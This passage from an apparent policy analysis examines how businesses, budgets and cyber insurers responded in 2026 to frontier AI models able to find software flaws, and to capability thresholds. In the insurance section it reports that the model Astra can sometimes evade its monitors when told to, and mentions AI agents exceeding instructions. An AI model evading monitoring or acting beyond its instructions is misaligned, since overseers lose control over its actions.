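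Other responses to the incident followed that summer. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published emergency guidance for security chiefs on July 28. Members of NVIDIA's alliance later drafted a scheme for confidentially sharing lessons from AI security incidents, and Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* put it out for comment.

It is harder to tell what prompted the open letter of August 27. More than 150 organisations, including Google and Microsoft, called for cyber defence to become "an immediate leadership priority" and asked AI companies to give critical infrastructure access, money and training. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) connected the letter to the recent breaches, but by August 27 the signatories had also known about Astra for 20 days. OpenAI announced its $1 billion a week after the letter.

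### What happened to security budgets

A May 2026 survey of 456 organisations by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, appears to show a large response. It found that 78 percent had heard of models like Mythos. IBM (2026), which sells security products, reports that 85 percent planned to raise security spending after learning what frontier models could do. In the original study, only 64 percent had planned to do so after suffering a breach of their own.

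But most companies were already planning to spend more before Mythos. In a February survey of 750 IT decision-makers, commissioned by the security company Exabeam, 95 percent expected to increase their security budgets in 2026, and 74 percent expected growth of at least 10 percent, according to CFOtech US's *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (2026). The two surveys had different groups of respondents, so the difference between 95 and 85 percent isn't evidence of a decline. Because so many companies planned increases before Mythos, we can't infer much about the cause from a stated plan to spend more.

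Actual budgets changed much less. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) describes a September survey in which security budgets had risen 5 percent, compared with 4 percent a year earlier. For a company that spends $30 million a year on security, the extra percentage point is $300,000. Even if AI caused all of that extra spending, it is a small response to a supposed transformation of hacking.

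Broader estimates show faster growth but no clear acceleration. The research firm Gartner expected worldwide security spending of about $244 billion in 2026, up roughly 12 percent, according to Khaleej Times' *Cybersecurity spending stays resilient as AI and digital risks reshape business priorities* (2026). The consultancy BCG also put growth in 2025 at 12 percent, so continued growth at that rate would account for the whole increase of about $26 billion. The two firms may count spending differently, and a forecast can miss a late change.

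The clearer change is in what companies buy. About seven in ten security chiefs in the September survey called AI their top priority for new spending. Holmes reported in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* that large companies have significantly raised planned spending on AI models that find vulnerabilities and on systems that monitor how employees use AI.

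Some of the extra work was unavoidable. The main American database of software flaws added nearly 17,500 entries in October, about four times as many as a year earlier, and companies have to attend to each one that affects their systems. International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026), an article produced with the help of Claude, dates the surge from the announcement of Mythos and reports that shares in the security company CrowdStrike had risen about 124 percent since that day. Investors evidently expected AI-found flaws to bring security companies more business, though share prices reflect many other things too.

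### Warning or visible capability

The best argument for thresholds is that they give defenders time and a common language. American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'* quotes Dimon praising Anthropic for "giving people a chance to study it, understand the vulnerabilities, come up with plans". He was speaking at an Anthropic event and his bank had early access, but his point is sensible, because a company can't patch its systems in time if it learns of a danger only on the day everybody gets the model.

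OpenAI gave 27 days' notice of Astra, about twice the average time open-source maintainers took to fix one serious flaw found by Mythos. That is enough for urgent patching but not for hiring a team or changing an annual budget. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for longer, and in June it expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Its restricted release gave defenders more time than the threshold did.

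The common language is ambiguous. Security teams already use "high" and "critical" to grade individual software flaws, as in Anthropic's count of 10,000, while OpenAI uses the same words to grade whole models. Anthropic restricted Mythos without applying any comparable label, so a bank could not have used the two companies' announcements to rank their models by danger.

Defenders could also see what the models did. Most engineers find a 27-year-old flaw in their own software, with a working attack, more persuasive than a company's classification. The sequence of events supports this. Banks, browser makers and software companies mobilised in response to Mythos in April with no threshold involved, and the July alliance followed an attack. OpenAI's warning in August added urgency to work already under way, and no outside organisation is known to have published a budget tied to the Critical rating.

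A defender of frameworks could reply that developers measure hacking ability before release partly because their frameworks require it. The frameworks would then produce the evidence that outsiders react to, even if those outsiders don't care about the label. This is probably true of some tests at OpenAI. It explains less about Mythos, because Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to its general strength in coding, which any developer would measure for commercial reasons.

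### What changed for business customers

The Critical rating brought restrictions and interruptions for companies that used Astra. When OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before it continues. If a customer's own software is calling the model directly, the task stops instead. A company that runs long jobs this way therefore has to plan for sudden failures.

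OpenAI runs and pays for this monitoring itself. This is efficient because one company can build the monitor once for everybody, but it means the rating gave customers little reason to buy their own monitoring.

Daybreak partners, who have special access, have more to do. Depending on the work, they may have to verify identities, agree the limits of each test, keep logs and have a person supervise. They can use the models on a client's behalf but can't give the client access. OpenAI published these conditions when its cyber models were still rated High, so they did not result from a Critical rating. Outside testers are a closer example of such an effect. In its August 7 warning, OpenAI promised to send them recommended security controls for high-risk evaluations. Adopting these controls would cost the testers money.

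Cloud providers pass on a developer's restrictions, so customers can't avoid them by buying the model through a cloud service. Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services, but only because Anthropic had admitted them to the programme.

In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to request model or system cards, among other documents, when they buy large language models. The instruction carried out an order against ideological bias in AI, so a vendor could satisfy it with a card that contains little about hacking. A contract clause that let a customer leave if the developer weakened a named threshold would bind the developer to its framework far more strongly.

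### What insurers need to know

An insurer that covers cyberattacks has to estimate how often its clients will be attacked and how many will be attacked at once. IBM puts the average cost of a breach at about $5 million. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies and each has a 2 percent chance of a breach in a year, it can expect 20 breaches and $100 million in losses. But if attackers use AI to find a flaw in software that 200 of the companies share, the insurer could face $1 billion in claims within days.

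OpenAI's definition of Critical is relevant to the second estimate because it describes a model that can attack many well-protected systems. An underwriter could reasonably treat the first such model as a sign that simultaneous losses had become more likely. The safeguards on Astra would be less reassuring, since attackers can use someone else's model, including open Chinese ones that are only months behind. Trium Cyber, a cyber insurer, concluded from Dimon's remarks on Mythos that even banks with large security budgets should expect more risk in the near term.

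Insurers were already limiting their exposure to AI before any OpenAI model reached High in cybersecurity. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. Such exclusions depend on whether generative AI caused the harm, regardless of whether the model's developer has a strict safety framework or none.

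Another approach rewards precautions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. The audits examine the agent a business sells or uses, so that business's own controls matter more than what the model's developer has promised to do if the model reaches a threshold.

A developer's framework is also weak evidence that its customers took care, and it could even count against them. OpenAI has published the finding that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when told to, so a company that let the model move money without supervision would have trouble claiming it had not been warned.

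Frameworks would matter more in a policy that covered the developer's own liability. An insurer could make cover conditional on following the framework and require notice of any change to it. A developer that skipped a promised test would then risk having to pay for an accident itself, which could cost far more than California's $1 million fine. To price such a policy, the insurer would need to know who pays when an AI agent goes beyond its instructions. Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that the industry still needs agreed rules on this.
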